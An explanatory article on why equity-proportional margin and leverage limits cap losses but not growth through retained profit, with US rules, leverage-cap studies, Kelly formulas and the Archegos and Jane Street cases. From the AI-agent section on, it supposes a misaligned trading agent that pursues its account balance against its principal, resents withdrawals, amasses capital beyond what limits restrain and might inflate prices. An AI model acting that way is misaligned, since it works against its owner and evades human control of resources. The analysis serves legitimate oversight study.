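# Why leverage limits tied to an account's own equity restrain losses but not growth through profit

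## What do margin and credit limits measure?

Margin trading means buying securities partly with borrowed money, usually lent by the broker who handles the trade. The securities serve as collateral for the loan. Regulators and brokers restrict how much an account may borrow, and most of their restrictions allow an account to hold more when it has more money of its own. Many ordinary credit limits work similarly, since a bank that lends against a house or a company's assets also wants the borrower to own a certain share outright.

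An account's equity is what would remain after it repaid all its debts. Its leverage is the value of its positions divided by its equity. A margin requirement is the share of a position's value that the account's equity must cover. The initial requirement applies when the account opens the position, and the maintenance requirement applies while the account holds it. If equity falls below the maintenance requirement and the customer does not make up the difference, the broker forcibly sells some or all of the positions, which traders call liquidation.

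### One small account

Suppose an investor with $100,000 borrows another $100,000 from her broker and buys $200,000 of shares. Her equity is $100,000, her leverage is 2, and the maintenance requirement is 25%. The table shows how her account changes as the shares lose value and the loan stays the same, ignoring interest.

| Value of the shares | Loan | Equity | Leverage | Equity as a share of the position |
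|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 2.0 | 50% |
| $160,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 | 2.7 | 37.5% |
| $133,333 | $100,000 | $33,333 | 4.0 | 25% |
| $120,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 | 6.0 | 16.7% |

Her leverage has tripled by the last row, even though she has bought nothing since the first day, because losses reduce her equity while her debt stays the same. The account reaches its limit when the shares are worth $133,333. If their value falls below that, the broker makes a margin call, a demand that the customer deposit money or reduce the position.

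Say the shares have already dropped to $120,000 by the time anyone acts. The account needs equity of $30,000 (a quarter of $120,000) but has only $20,000. The investor can pay in the missing $10,000. If she doesn't, the broker can sell $40,000 of the shares and put the proceeds towards the loan. That leaves shares worth $80,000, a debt of $60,000 and the same $20,000 of equity, which is again a quarter of the position. The sale shrinks the position until her remaining equity meets the requirement, but it recovers none of her losses.

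A margin requirement measures the ratio of an account's equity to its position. An account with $100 million of equity and $200 million of shares has the same ratio as the investor with $100,000 of equity and $200,000 of shares, although its position is a thousand times as large. A limit stated as a multiple of the account's own equity, as this one is, is an equity-proportional limit. An absolute limit is a fixed amount or number of contracts, or a share of something other than the account's equity, such as the total market in a commodity.

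### Whom the rules protect

Margin limits protect the lender first. In the example, the investor bears the first $100,000 of losses, and the broker is exposed only if the shares fall below $100,000 and she cannot pay the rest. The maintenance requirement makes the broker act earlier, while the shares are still worth $33,333 more than the loan. Whether that is enough to protect the broker depends on how fast prices move.

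US rules also protect the broker's own solvency, and thereby the people who deal with the broker. If a customer's margin shortfall is still unpaid after five business days, the broker must deduct it when computing its net capital, the buffer that regulators require every broker to keep.

Margin rules also protect customers and the wider market. The law firm King & Spalding's *FINRA Adopts Sweeping Changes to Margin Requirements for Day Trading* (2026) says the American margin rules are meant to protect customers from excessive leverage and to reduce the risk that customers' trading creates for brokers. It adds that the federal rule on stock-market credit is also meant to limit systemic risk, the danger that losses at one firm spread to others. Customers get less protection than brokers or the wider market. They can still lose everything they put in, and no margin rule requires them to trade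 well or to have a good reason for trading.

Losses hurt all these parties. A broker does not need protection from a client who keeps making money and repays her loans, and the margin rules do not provide any.

### The US rules since June 2026

Two sets of rules govern an ordinary American margin account. Regulation T, issued by the Federal Reserve Board, sets the initial requirement at 50% for most shares, so $100,000 supports a purchase of at most $200,000. After the purchase, Rule 4210 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's government-supervised self-regulator, sets a basic maintenance requirement of 25% for shares that a customer has bought. Brokers may demand more. King & Spalding note that the stricter rule applies where the two sets overlap.

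Until this year, Rule 4210 also had separate rules for people who buy and sell the same security on the same day. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator that must approve FINRA's rules, described them in its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2026). A customer who made four or more such day trades within five business days became a "pattern day trader", unless those trades were 6% or less of her total trades. She then had to keep at least $25,000 of equity in the account at all times. Her "day-trading buying power" in shares was four times what remained of her equity at the previous day's close after subtracting the maintenance margin on what she already held. If she exceeded that limit, the multiple dropped to two and she received a margin call. If she left the call unpaid for five business days, she could trade only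 with cash on hand for 90 days or until she paid.

On April 14, 2026, the SEC approved the abolition of this regime. The replacement took effect on June 4, but FINRA (2026) told brokers that firms needing more time may phase it in until October 20, 2027. Until then, the rules that apply to a day trader can depend on her broker.

The new standards apply whether or not the customer counts as a day trader. They are based on the intraday margin level, which is the cash she could withdraw at a given moment and still meet the maintenance requirement. If the account is below that requirement, the level is negative, and its size is the amount of cash she would have to add. The intraday margin deficit is essentially the largest shortfall that any purchase, short sale, withdrawal or similar transaction leaves during the day.

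The small account shows how this works. At the start of the day the investor has $100,000 of equity and $200,000 of shares, so she needs $50,000 and her intraday margin level is plus $50,000. At eleven o'clock she buys $300,000 of a second stock. She now holds $500,000 of shares and needs $125,000 of equity, but she still has only $100,000, so the level is minus $25,000. At two o'clock she sells the second stock for what she paid. By the evening the account looks just as it did in the morning. It has nevertheless run an intraday margin deficit of $25,000, and she has to make that good, either by paying in $25,000 or by selling $100,000 of her original shares, which frees the same amount of margin. (Regulation T would not have caught this, because it combines a day's transactions before it tests them.)

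Her broker could also have stopped the trade. Firms may monitor accounts in real time and block any order that would create or enlarge a deficit. Under that system, she could have bought only $200,000 of the second stock. Firms may instead do a single calculation at the end of the day. If a customer makes a practice of not paying promptly, and a deficit remains after five business days, the firm must prevent her from adding to her debt or short positions for 90 days or until she has paid. Small shortfalls do not count towards such a practice. The threshold is the lower of 5% of equity and $1,000, which for this investor is $1,000.

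FINRA argued for the change partly because the reasons for the old rules no longer applied. One reason was that commissions would consume the returns of customers who traded too often, but many customers now pay no commission. FINRA also expects the new standards to catch exposures that build up and disappear within a day, such as those in options that customers trade on the day they expire. The SEC order repeats both arguments.

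Accounts used for frequent day trading must now hold equity in proportion to their actual exposure at each point in the day, rather than a fixed minimum of $25,000. The old minimum kept small accounts out of frequent day trading but never restricted large ones, and accounts that met it already had buying power that was a multiple of their equity.

Another fixed amount remains, and it works in the same direction. Some customers have portfolio margin accounts, in which the requirement depends on the estimated risk of all the positions together. FINRA explains that such an account with less than $5 million of equity must keep margin for intraday risk on much the same terms as for positions held at the end of the day. Above $5 million, the broker only has to monitor intraday risk under its own written procedures. Looser rules for richer accounts make sense if the concern is that customers may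 be unable to cover their losses.

### When the trader is an AI agent

So far we have assumed that the person who decides on the trades also owns the money, or at least wants what the owner wants. We can no longer assume this when the principal, the person or firm that owns the money, hands its use to an agent. The agent may be a fund manager or, increasingly plausibly, an AI system. Economists have studied for decades how the interests of human agents drift away from those of their principals. Here, a misaligned agent is an AI system that pursues aims its principal did not intend and would not approve.

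We can say that a machine has aims without meaning that it has anything like human motives. *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* compares this to a chess program, which "aims" for checkmate in the sense that it makes choices and plans that lead there. A trading system could aim at the wrong thing in the same sense. Suppose a firm trains an agent by rewarding it whenever its account balance goes up. The firm wants profits that it can spend, but the agent may have learned to aim for a high balance, in which case every withdrawal by the firm is a setback for the agent.

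Misalignment in trading software is easy to confuse with a malfunction or a strategy that is merely unexpected. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes reinforcement learning algorithms, which try out actions in different market conditions, keep updating their estimates of what pays best, and arrive at strategies that the people they represent would not have envisioned. Such a strategy can still serve its owner's aim. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech published by the Bank of England, Hall suggested that a tiny change in market prices might flip a neural network's signal from buy to strong sell, much as an imperceptible change to a picture can make an image classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. That would be a malfunction, and a trader that misreads the market will probably lose money, which is the case margin rules exist to address.

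The harder case is an agent that reads the market well but wants something else. Capital would help such an agent with almost any aim, because money buys computing power, data, services and other people's labour. AI safety researchers use the term instrumental convergence for this pattern, in which very different final aims lead to the same intermediate ones. In one stock example, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips ends up converting the earth into paperclip factories. In another, a machine seizes all available resources to compute digits of pi. *Examples of Superintelligence Risk* quotes both and calls the whole collection "kind of silly". That is a fair judgement of their realism, but the point about resources doesn't depend on such extreme cases. It applies less to an agent whose aim a few thousand dollars would satisfy, since that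 agent has little reason to accumulate millions.

The same behaviour may also arise without a fixed final aim. *What failure looks like* argues that machine-learning training, like a competitive economy or an ecosystem, can produce "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence and may come to dominate a system. This is a conjecture about how training could go, and it does not show that any trading system has developed such patterns.

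Trading is a useful case to reason about because an agent's gains arrive as money in an account, and the limits on that account are public and exact. It is perhaps not where a very capable agent would do best. Founding a company around an important new product might earn far more, and long-horizon traders compete with some of the best human forecasters.

Discussions of AI and money tend to confuse the size of a position, the wealth in the account, and the right to spend that wealth. In the example, the position is $200,000 and the wealth is $100,000, but neither figure determines who may spend the wealth. An agent with permission to buy and sell shares may have no permission to pay a bill. Margin rules limit the position relative to the wealth, while the right to spend that wealth depends on the contract between the owner and whoever trades on the owner's behalf.

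The thesis is that limits proportional to equity restrain how much a misaligned agent can lose relative to its capital, but not how much capital it can build up by retaining its profits. Any ceiling on that capital has to come from the size of the market, absolute limits, the principal or the authorities.

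## How far do these limits hold down losses?

An account with leverage of 2 loses 2% of its equity when its positions lose 1% of their value, and an account with leverage of 50 loses 50%. A cap on leverage therefore also caps the share of equity an account can lose from a given price fall. This is true whatever the trader's reason for taking the position, and whether the trader is a person or a program. The claim that leverage limits restrain losses is mostly arithmetic, and it holds as long as the broker can sell in time.

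### From leverage to liquidation

Take an account with equity E and leverage L. It holds positions worth LE and owes (L − 1)E. If the positions lose a fraction x of their value, the debt stays the same and the remaining equity is

E(1 − Lx).

An account with leverage L loses all its equity when its holdings fall in value by a fraction 1/L. At 2:1, a fall of 50% wipes out the account. At 50:1, the most that American brokers may offer retail customers on major currency pairs, a fall of 2% is enough.

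The broker should act before that. If the maintenance requirement is m, liquidation begins when equity has dropped to a fraction m of what the positions are worth:

(1 − Lx) / (L(1 − x)) = m.

Solving for x gives the price fall that triggers liquidation, which we can call d:

d = (1 − mL) / (L(1 − m)).

For the investor in the earlier example, L is 2 and m is 0.25, so d is 0.5/1.5, or 33.3%, which matches the fall from $200,000 to $133,333. The next table applies the formula to other starting points, with the same 25% requirement.

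| Leverage at the start | Fall that triggers liquidation | Fall that wipes out equity | Share of equity left when liquidation begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 55.6% | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| 2.0 | 33.3% | 50% | 33.3% |
| 3.0 | 11.1% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 4.0 | 0% | 25% | 100% |

As the last column shows, the less an account has borrowed, the more of its own money it can lose before the maintenance rule has any effect. An account without debt can lose everything without a margin call. This fits the rule's first purpose, which is to protect the lender. The cap on leverage is what limits the owner's loss from a given price fall. Liquidation begins only after much of that loss has occurred.

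The cap limits losses as a share of equity, not as a dollar amount. At 2:1 leverage, a 20% fall in asset prices costs every account 40% of its equity, which is $4,000 for an account with $10,000 in equity and $4 million for one with $10 million.

The cap does not limit what an account can lose over many trades. An agent that loses 5% of its equity every week, and cuts its positions each time to stay at 2:1, never comes near the maintenance requirement. After a year it has about 7% of its starting equity left. If the principal keeps topping up the account, the total loss can exceed the most the account ever held.

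### When prices jump

So far we have assumed that the broker can sell at roughly the liquidation price, which is fair if prices slide gradually. Suppose the broker keeps selling just enough to restore the 25% ratio, which holds leverage at 4. A further 10% slide then leaves 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the equity that remained when the selling began. The account loses equity quickly but never quite reaches zero, because the position shrinks along with the equity.

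Sometimes there are no trades on the way down. At the moment when liquidation should begin, equity is a fraction m of the position's value, so the account ends up in debt if the next available price is lower by more than m. For American shares that takes a jump of more than 25%, which is rare except in single companies with very bad news. For a currency position with a cushion of 1% or 2%, it takes a jump of only that size. (Short positions have the same problem in the other direction, and a price can rise by more than 100%.)

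The best-known example is the Swiss franc's jump on January 15, 2015. The Swiss National Bank had kept the euro from falling below 1.20 francs for more than three years. It gave up this policy without warning that day, and within minutes the euro was worth less than one franc. A fall from 1.20 to 1.00 is 16.7%. A client with 10,000 francs who had bought euros at 50:1 held a position of 500,000 francs, so that fall cost her 83,333 francs. She lost her 10,000 and owed her broker another 73,333. At 5:1, the same fall would have cost her 8,333 francs and left her with 1,667.

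FXCM, then one of the largest retail currency brokers in the United States, announced that its clients owed it about $225 million after that morning. It needed a $300 million emergency loan from the investment company Leucadia to stay in business. The American cap of 50:1 had been in force for more than four years, but it was far too loose for a jump of this kind. There had been little sign of one coming while a central bank held the currency in place.

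European regulators later addressed the client's side of this problem with negative balance protection, which stops retail clients from losing more than the money in their accounts. Mondaq's *CFDS And Retail Clients 3 Month Restriction On Marketing Distribution And Sale* describes it as a backstop for when prices move too suddenly for the automatic close-out to work in time. The broker bears the excess loss instead, and a large enough price jump can still bankrupt it.

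### Two experiments with lower leverage

Traders might respond to a cap by trading less and losing less, or they might look for risk elsewhere. The formulas do not account for these responses, but researchers could study them after rule changes in the United States in 2010 and the European Union in 2018 by comparing traders who faced a new cap with similar traders who did not.

From October 2010, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives and retail currency trading, capped leverage for retail customers at 50:1 on major currency pairs and 20:1 on others. European traders, often customers of the same brokers, faced no such cap. *Should retail investors' leverage be limited?* (Heimer and Simsek, 2017) compared 1,193 American traders with 1,479 Europeans from May 2010 to April 2011. Its data came from a social network for traders that collected transactions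 directly from the brokers, so traders could not choose which trades to report.

Before the cap, the fifth of American traders who used the most leverage lost an average of 44% a month, while the fifth who used the least lost 3%. After the cap, the gap between the two groups narrowed from 41 to 18 percentage points. European traders with high leverage also did somewhat better in those months. After allowing for this, Heimer and Simsek credit the cap with an improvement of 18 points a month, about 40% of what the high-leverage Americans had been losing. Traders with low leverage saw no significant change. *Give 'em Enough Rope?*, a working paper on the same cap, reports a reduction of up to three-quarters of the loss per trade.

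These effects are large for a cap that still let a 2% move wipe out an account, and the formulas explain only part of them. Heimer and Simsek estimate that most of the improvement came from lower trading costs. A currency trader pays the broker through the gap between the buying and selling prices, which applies to the whole position, including borrowed money. At 50:1, a cost of 0.02% of the position is 1% of the trader's equity. The cap reduced monthly trading volume by 23%, which saved traders the costs of the trades they no longer made. Under Heimer and Simsek's lowest cost assumption, the high-leverage group's loss of 44% a month would have been 17% before costs.

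The cap mainly helped people who were paying heavily for trades that earned them nothing. It would also help an AI agent with a bad strategy, because trading costs rise with volume for any trader.

On August 1, 2018, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, intervened in the market for contracts for difference (CFDs), in which a client and a broker settle the change in an asset's price without the client owning the asset. ESMA reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority had reviewed CFD accounts that firms managed or advised on for their clients, and that 76% of those clients lost money, on average £9,000 each.

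The new caps ran from 30:1 for major currency pairs to 5:1 for individual shares and 2:1 for cryptocurrencies, according to FinanceFeeds' *ESMA bans offering of binary options to retail investors*. Brokers also had to close a client's positions once the account was down to half the required margin. If a client puts up only the minimum and the requirement stays at its opening level, the broker must close the position after the price falls 10% at 5:1, or 1.7% at 30:1.

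Pelster (2022, *The leverage substitution*) followed 49,696 clients of one international CFD platform between March and December 2018. The new rules applied to 28,694 of them, and the others lived outside the EU. He concentrated on shares, where maximum leverage had dropped from 10:1 to 5:1. Average leverage fell from 6.6 to 4.7 among the affected clients and hardly changed among the others.

The affected clients also switched to more volatile shares and traded cryptocurrencies more often. This restored some of the risk the cap had removed, because a position's volatility is the asset's volatility multiplied by the leverage. Pelster puts the increase in share volatility at about 7% of the average for the shares they traded. If we simply combine the two averages, a typical position became roughly a quarter less volatile, compared with the 29% reduction that the fall in leverage alone would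 suggest.

Returns improved on average and varied less, as they had in the United States. But the clients who had used high leverage before the change, and who should have had the most to gain, did not earn higher returns afterwards. They also moved most strongly into riskier shares. In the United States, by contrast, the heaviest users of leverage gained the most. One possible reason for the difference is that the American traders dealt mostly in a few major currencies, which offer less room to switch to something riskier.

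Critics of the European caps could also cite ESMA's finding, reported in LeapRate's *ESMA admits*, that a smaller share of accounts was profitable in August 2018, after the caps, than in August 2017. I would not put much weight on that comparison, because the markets were different in the two months and an account that loses £100 instead of £1,000 still counts as unprofitable. Alongside the caps, ESMA also required standard risk warnings and banned the bonuses that brokers had used to attract clients, so even a clean before-and-after comparison could not isolate the effect of leverage.

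Euromoney's *Europe's retail FX CFD ban 'ineffective' before being scrapped* makes a more serious complaint, that there was little evidence the caps had done anything except push business offshore. Pelster found forum posts by traders looking for foreign brokers outside the rules. His study cannot show how many moved to one, because it includes only people who traded on the platform both before and after the change. A cap protects only the accounts it covers, and its effect on those who stayed may look better than its effect on everyone who was trading at the start.

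### Mistakes that a cap prevents

Besides lowering costs, a leverage cap reduces losses by making it harder for traders to put off selling losing positions. Many investors sell their winning positions too early and hold on to their losing ones, which economists call the disposition effect. They delay because selling at a loss means admitting it. Borrowing makes the delay easier, because a trader can take a new opportunity without selling the old loser to pay for it.

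A leverage cap prevents this. Once traders have borrowed as much as they may, they have to sell something before they can buy anything else, so keeping a losing position leaves them less money for new trades. In *Biased by Choice*, Heimer and Imas (2022) found that retail traders under a leverage restriction timed their trades better and showed a smaller disposition effect. They then reproduced the result in two separate experiments. In an earlier draft, *Doing Less with More*, they note that this is odd under standard theory, in which having more options never makes an investor worse off because she can ignore the ones she does not want.

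The evidence from human traders probably overstates this benefit for an AI agent, because a program that has no reluctance to book a loss gains nothing from a rule that forces it to. An agent might have picked up that reluctance from human trading data, but that would have to be shown.

Forced sales can also do harm. UCLA Anderson Review's *One Data Set That Warns Against Margin Trading* summarises a 2021 draft of a study of 10,822 Chinese futures traders between 2014 and 2016. Forced liquidation lowered a trader's daily return by more than 26% on average, and once the researchers accounted for these liquidations, leverage by itself explained almost nothing about who did badly. A liquidated trader has sold near the bottom and misses any recovery. A cap on opening leverage makes such sales less likely, but a strict maintenance requirement without a lower cap makes them more likely.

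### The traders who do not lose

This evidence comes mainly from people who lose money, because most retail traders with high leverage do. The thesis also makes a claim about traders who win, and the closest test of that claim uses Chinese data. In *Leverage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Subrahmanyam, Tang and colleagues (2024) studied how returns changed for skilled and unskilled investors when regulators raised margin requirements. Returns rose and became less volatile for investors as a whole, but skilled investors' returns fell.

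An equity-proportional limit therefore reduces a good trader's profits. If each dollar of equity can support only half the position, a strategy that works earns roughly half as much on that dollar, and the account grows more slowly, though the limit still doesn't cap its growth. Very few traders appear to be in this position. In the 2021 draft, only eight of the 10,822 traders used leverage to their advantage, according to UCLA Anderson Review. They traded between 42 and 479 times a day and earned an annual net return about 50% higher for each additional unit of leverage. Eight people are too few to show much about skilled traders in general, though software can trade hundreds of times a day more easily than people can.

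None of these studies measured whether a cap limits the wealth a consistently profitable trader builds up. They measured returns, volume, volatility and trading mistakes, mostly over a year or less. The American data were particularly unsuited to the question because the median trader appeared in them for only four months and the main results weighted every trader equally, regardless of account size. When Heimer and Simsek weighted the returns by account size, the results became too noisy to use, because a few traders had far more money than all the others.

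## Why do the same limits leave growth through profit open?

Those studies leave the question of growth open, but the form of the rule already settles part of it. If L is the highest permitted leverage, the rule is

position ≤ L × equity.

The limit caps the ratio of an account's position to its equity. If both double, or grow a millionfold, the ratio stays the same and an account that met the limit still meets it. The limit therefore doesn't cap the position at any fixed amount of money.

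### One round of profit

Suppose an account with equity of 100 borrows another 100 and buys shares worth 200. If prices rise by 10%, the shares are worth 220, the debt is still 100, and equity is 120. A 2:1 limit now permits a position of 240, so the account may borrow another 20 to buy more shares.

The account does not have to sell anything before buying more, because paper gains count towards equity. Calculating the limit under Regulation T gives the same result. The rule requires 110 of equity against shares worth 220, and the account has 120, so the extra 10 supports new purchases of 20.

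If the account buys the extra shares and prices rise by 10% again, its equity is 144 and its permitted position 288. After ten such rounds, equity is 619 and the permitted position 1,238. Losses reduce the permitted position in dollars. If the first move had been a 10% drop, equity would have been 80 and the permitted position 160.

An account that stops buying moves away from its leverage limit as it profits. If prices double and the debt stays at 100, the shares are worth 400, equity is 300 and leverage falls from 2 to 1.33. If the account then sells everything and repays the loan, it holds 300 in cash and no position. The limit applies only to positions, so it does not stop an account from keeping what it has earned.

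### How much a cap slows growth

A standard formula from the mathematics of investing gives the long-run growth rate of an account that holds its leverage constant:

g = r + ℓ(μ − r) − ℓ²σ²/2.

Here g is the account's yearly growth rate, with continuous compounding, and r is the interest rate it earns on cash and pays on loans. The asset has an average yearly return of μ, so μ − r is the reward for holding it instead of cash. Its volatility σ is the standard deviation of its yearly return. The trader chooses the leverage ℓ, up to the cap L.

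The middle term is the benefit of leverage, and each extra unit of leverage adds the same amount. The last term reduces growth because a gain and a loss of the same percentage do not cancel. An account with no borrowing that gains 10% and then loses 10% ends with 99% of what it had. At 2:1, it gains 20%, loses 20%, and ends with 96%. Doubling the leverage quadruples the loss from 1% to 4%, which is why ℓ is squared.

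Since the benefit rises in a straight line and the cost rises with the square, growth is fastest at some leverage in between. One more unit of leverage adds μ − r and costs ℓσ², and the two are equal at

ℓ* = (μ − r)/σ².

Investors call this the Kelly leverage, after John Kelly of Bell Labs, who published the underlying rule in 1956 for a gambler deciding how much to bet.

Suppose r is 3%, μ − r is 8% and σ is 16%. These figures are slightly generous for a broad index of American shares, so an investor needs no edge, meaning a return beyond what the market pays for the risk taken, to earn them. The Kelly leverage is 0.08/0.0256, or 3.125. The last column of the table gives the chance that the account will ever drop to half its starting equity. When g is positive, this chance is 0.5 raised to the power 2g/(ℓ²σ²).

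| Leverage | Growth rate per year | Years to double | Chance of ever falling to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7% | 7.1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 13.9% | 5.0 | 15% |
| 3.125 | 15.5% | 4.5 | 42% |
| 5 | 11.0% | 6.3 | 79% |
| 6.25 | 3.0% | 23.1 | 96% |
| 8 | −14.9% | never | 100% |

With a 2:1 cap, this investor's money takes about half a year longer to double than it would at the best leverage without a cap. A thousandfold increase takes 50 years instead of 45. The actual delay is shorter because brokers charge more for loans than they pay on cash. If borrowing costs two percentage points more than r, the best leverage drops to 2.3, and the cap delays each doubling by about a month.

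Leverage above the Kelly level of 3.125 slows growth and makes ruin more likely. At twice that level, the account does no better than cash in the long run, and above about 6.6 it shrinks, even though the asset has a high average return. A 2:1 cap keeps leverage below all of these levels.

The cap also protects against overestimating μ, which is easy to do because nobody knows it exactly. Suppose the true μ is 4% but the trader believes it is 8%. She chooses leverage of 3.125, twice the correct figure, and her long-run growth is 3%, the same as if she had held cash. With a 2:1 cap, her growth is 5.9%.

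An AI agent may need this protection more than a person does. The average of all possible outcomes always grows faster with more leverage, at r + ℓ(μ − r), because very large gains in a few outcomes raise the average. At leverage of 8, that average grows at 67% a year while the typical account loses about 14% a year. An agent that tries to maximise its expected balance, without allowing for the chance of ruin, would borrow as much as its broker permits and probably destroy its capital. A cap of 2:1 lets it keep trading, which its principal may not want if their aims differ.

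### When the cap costs more

Those results depend on the asset having ordinary volatility. A strategy with small, steady gains would benefit far more from borrowing. If it returned 10% above the interest rate with a volatility of 5%, the Kelly leverage would be 40:1. At 2:1, the account would grow at 22.5% a year and take about 31 years to increase a thousandfold, compared with fewer than eight years at 10:1.

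The formula's optimal leverage of 40:1 would shorten this to three to four years, but a sudden 2.5% price move against the trader would then wipe out the account. The formula assumes that prices move smoothly and that the trader can adjust at every moment, and both assumptions become less safe as leverage increases.

So a leverage cap can slow growth for the kind of agent that should worry its principal most, one with a reliable edge and little risk. This fits the Chinese evidence on skilled investors from Subrahmanyam and colleagues. But the cap doesn't stop that growth, since the account in this example still doubles about every three years at 2:1, and a tighter ratio would only lengthen that period. With the figures in the table, even a rule that banned borrowing and required half of every account to be held in cash would leave a growth rate of 6.7% and a doubling time of a little over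 ten years.

### From a million to a billion without a loan

An agent with a strong enough strategy can ignore leverage limits because it never needs to borrow. Suppose it starts with $1 million and earns 50% a year on its own money. It would have about $11 million after six years, $130 million after twelve and $1 billion after seventeen. Its leverage never exceeds 1, so its equity covers 100% of its positions, four times the basic maintenance requirement, and it has no lender who could make a margin call.

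If a third of each year's profit goes to taxes and withdrawals, the same growth takes 24 years. At 20% a year with nothing taken out, it takes 38 years.

Earning 50% a year for seventeen years would be an extraordinary record, and the example also assumes that the strategy works as well with $500 million as with $1 million. That may well be false, but if it is, the market for whatever the agent trades is what limits growth. The leverage limit does not, because it would permit the agent to trade a trillion dollars of its own money just as it permits the first million.

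### Archegos: permitted exposure that grew with gains

Archegos Capital Management, which managed the investor Bill Hwang's private fortune, went through this process very quickly before it collapsed in March 2021. It traded mainly through total return swaps, contracts in which a bank pays the client any gains on a block of shares and the client pays the bank any losses, plus a financing charge. The client puts up margin worth a fraction of the shares' value. The bank usually buys the shares itself, so its gains on them cover what it owes the client.

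According to the SEC's announcement of fraud charges (SEC 2022), Archegos was worth about $1.5 billion and had $10 billion of exposure in March 2020. At its peak in March 2021, it was worth more than $36 billion and had $160 billion of exposure. Most of the increase in value came late. According to an amended complaint reproduced in FX News Group's *SEC amends complaint against Archegos, Bill Hwang*, the firm grew from around $4 billion to over $36 billion in just under six months.

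Leverage, measured as exposure divided by equity, fell by a third, from about 6.7 at the start of that year to 4.4 at the peak. Exposure grew sixteenfold over the same period, but leverage fell because equity grew even faster. A bank that knew both totals but looked only at their ratio would have concluded that its client was becoming safer.

Higher leverage makes each round of buying larger than in the 2:1 example. At 5:1, equity of 100 supports a position of 500. If prices rise by 10%, the position is worth 550, equity is 150 and the permitted position is 750. The client can add 200, compared with 20 at 2:1. Regulation T did not govern these swaps, so each bank and Archegos agreed on the leverage limit between themselves.

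Archegos's purchases also helped produce the gains that funded later purchases. Whenever it entered a new swap, the bank on the other side had to buy shares, and large orders push prices up. Business Insider, drawing on the SEC's figures, puts Archegos's position at 70% of the Chinese education company GSX Techedu and over 60% of one class of shares in the broadcaster Discovery. The SEC alleges that Hwang frequently entered into swaps with no economic purpose other than to drive prices up. Nobody can sell 70% of a company at the price quoted for the last few shares, so Hwang could never have cashed out the $36 billion.

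The same ratio magnified Archegos's losses when prices fell. With $36 billion of equity behind $160 billion of exposure, an average fall of 22.5% in its holdings was enough to wipe out its equity. Several of its largest holdings dropped sharply in March 2021, it could not meet its margin calls, and the banks sold the shares they held. Governance for Stakeholders (2023) puts the banks' losses at $10 billion.

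According to the SEC, Archegos also repeatedly misled its lenders about its exposure, the concentration of its positions and how easily it could sell them. The banks therefore extended more leverage than their risk tolerance would otherwise have allowed, according to the complaint as quoted in the NZ Herald. Hwang pleaded not guilty, but a Manhattan jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in July 2024. Two of his colleagues had pleaded guilty.

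These lies make Archegos weaker evidence about margin limits than it first appears. Its lenders evidently cared about more than the ratio of exposure to equity, or Archegos would have had little reason to mislead them about concentration. If they had known the truth, they might have stopped the growth much earlier for reasons other than that ratio. The case does show that paper gains can raise permitted exposure by tens of billions of dollars within months while leverage falls, but not that an account can build lasting wealth this way, since the wealth disappeared when Archegos could no longer support the prices.

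A misaligned agent that wants money to spend on computing power would gain little from raising the price of shares it could never sell, but one that has learned to aim for a high account balance, as in the first section's example, might find the strategy attractive for as long as it lasted.

### Jane Street: profits that stayed in the firm

Jane Street, an American trading firm with about 3,500 employees, is a better example of wealth that lasts longer. It is a market maker: it continuously offers to buy and sell shares, bonds, options and funds, and earns the small gap between its buying and selling prices. Sen reported for Reuters in April 2026 that the firm has taken no outside capital. Its members own it, and its equity grows when they leave profits in the business.

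Jane Street is private, but it discloses some figures to its debt investors, and journalists have obtained others. Bloomberg's *Jane Street doles out $2.7million payout per employee* puts members' equity at $45 billion, nearly 2,000% more than in 2016, which implies a little over $2 billion that year. The figures for 2019 and 2024 come from Global Trading's *Jane Street took 10% of of US equity market in 2024*, and the 2023 figure comes from The Star's *Jane Street scores US$10.6bil in trading haul* (2024).

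| Year | Members' equity | Average yearly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about $2.1 billion | |
| 2019 | $3.8 billion | about 20% |
| 2023 | $21.3 billion | 54% |
| 2024 | $29.9 billion | 40% |
| 2025 | $45 billion | about 50% |

Jane Street's growth averaged about 51% a year from 2019 to 2025, almost exactly the rate at which the imaginary agent turned a million dollars into a billion. Jane Street started with $3.8 billion, and it grew this fast even after paying its staff and distributing money to its owners. In 2025, according to Bloomberg, it had about $39.6 billion of trading revenue and paid $9.38 billion in compensation. S&P Global Ratings' *Jane Street Group LLC's Announced Term Loan B Upsizing Remains Consistent* (2025) mentions distributions to partners at the end of 2024, in the same period as a surge in equity.

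Unlike the imaginary agent, Jane Street borrows, and rating agencies watch its ratios. Outlook Business' *Jane Street To Repay $5.5 Bn Loan In Major Debt Overhaul* reports that Fitch put the firm's balance-sheet leverage at 6.2 in the first quarter of 2026 and would consider a downgrade at 10. A ceiling of 10 would allow Jane Street a balance sheet of $38 billion on its 2019 equity and $450 billion on its 2025 equity. In *Jane Street Group LLC* (2021), S&P Global Ratings similarly expected the firm's required margin to stay below 75% of its equity and its members' loans combined.

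These thresholds are not laws, but a downgrade would make borrowing more expensive. A firm can get closer to breaching them even when it is doing well. S&P Global Ratings' *Jane Street Group LLC 'BB' Ratings Affirmed Following New Notes Issuance* (April 2025) noted that record revenues had added considerable equity, but that Jane Street's risk-weighted assets, which count riskier positions more heavily, had grown even faster, weakening its capital position. A firm in that situation can cut its positions or keep more of its profits. Keeping more profits makes it richer, so a limit of this kind can encourage a firm to accumulate capital.

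Borrowing has also paid for some of the expansion. At the end of 2024, members' equity made up 74% of Jane Street's trading capital, according to Global Trading. In August 2026 the firm issued $14.6 billion of new notes. The DESK's *Jane Street launches giant bond issuance* (2026) reports that about $11 billion of this replaces older debt and the rest is for general purposes, including more trading capital. The table excludes borrowed money because it isn't members' equity. But borrowing enlarged the positions that earned the profits, and lenders offered the money because earlier profits had built up the firm's equity.

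Jane Street also profited from investments outside market making. It has invested in AI companies, including Anthropic, and its reported trading revenue includes gains on long-term investments. Briefs (2026), a business newsletter, reports net income of $10.3 billion for the first quarter of 2026, part of it from the rising value of such stakes. These gains can reverse before the firm sells the stakes.

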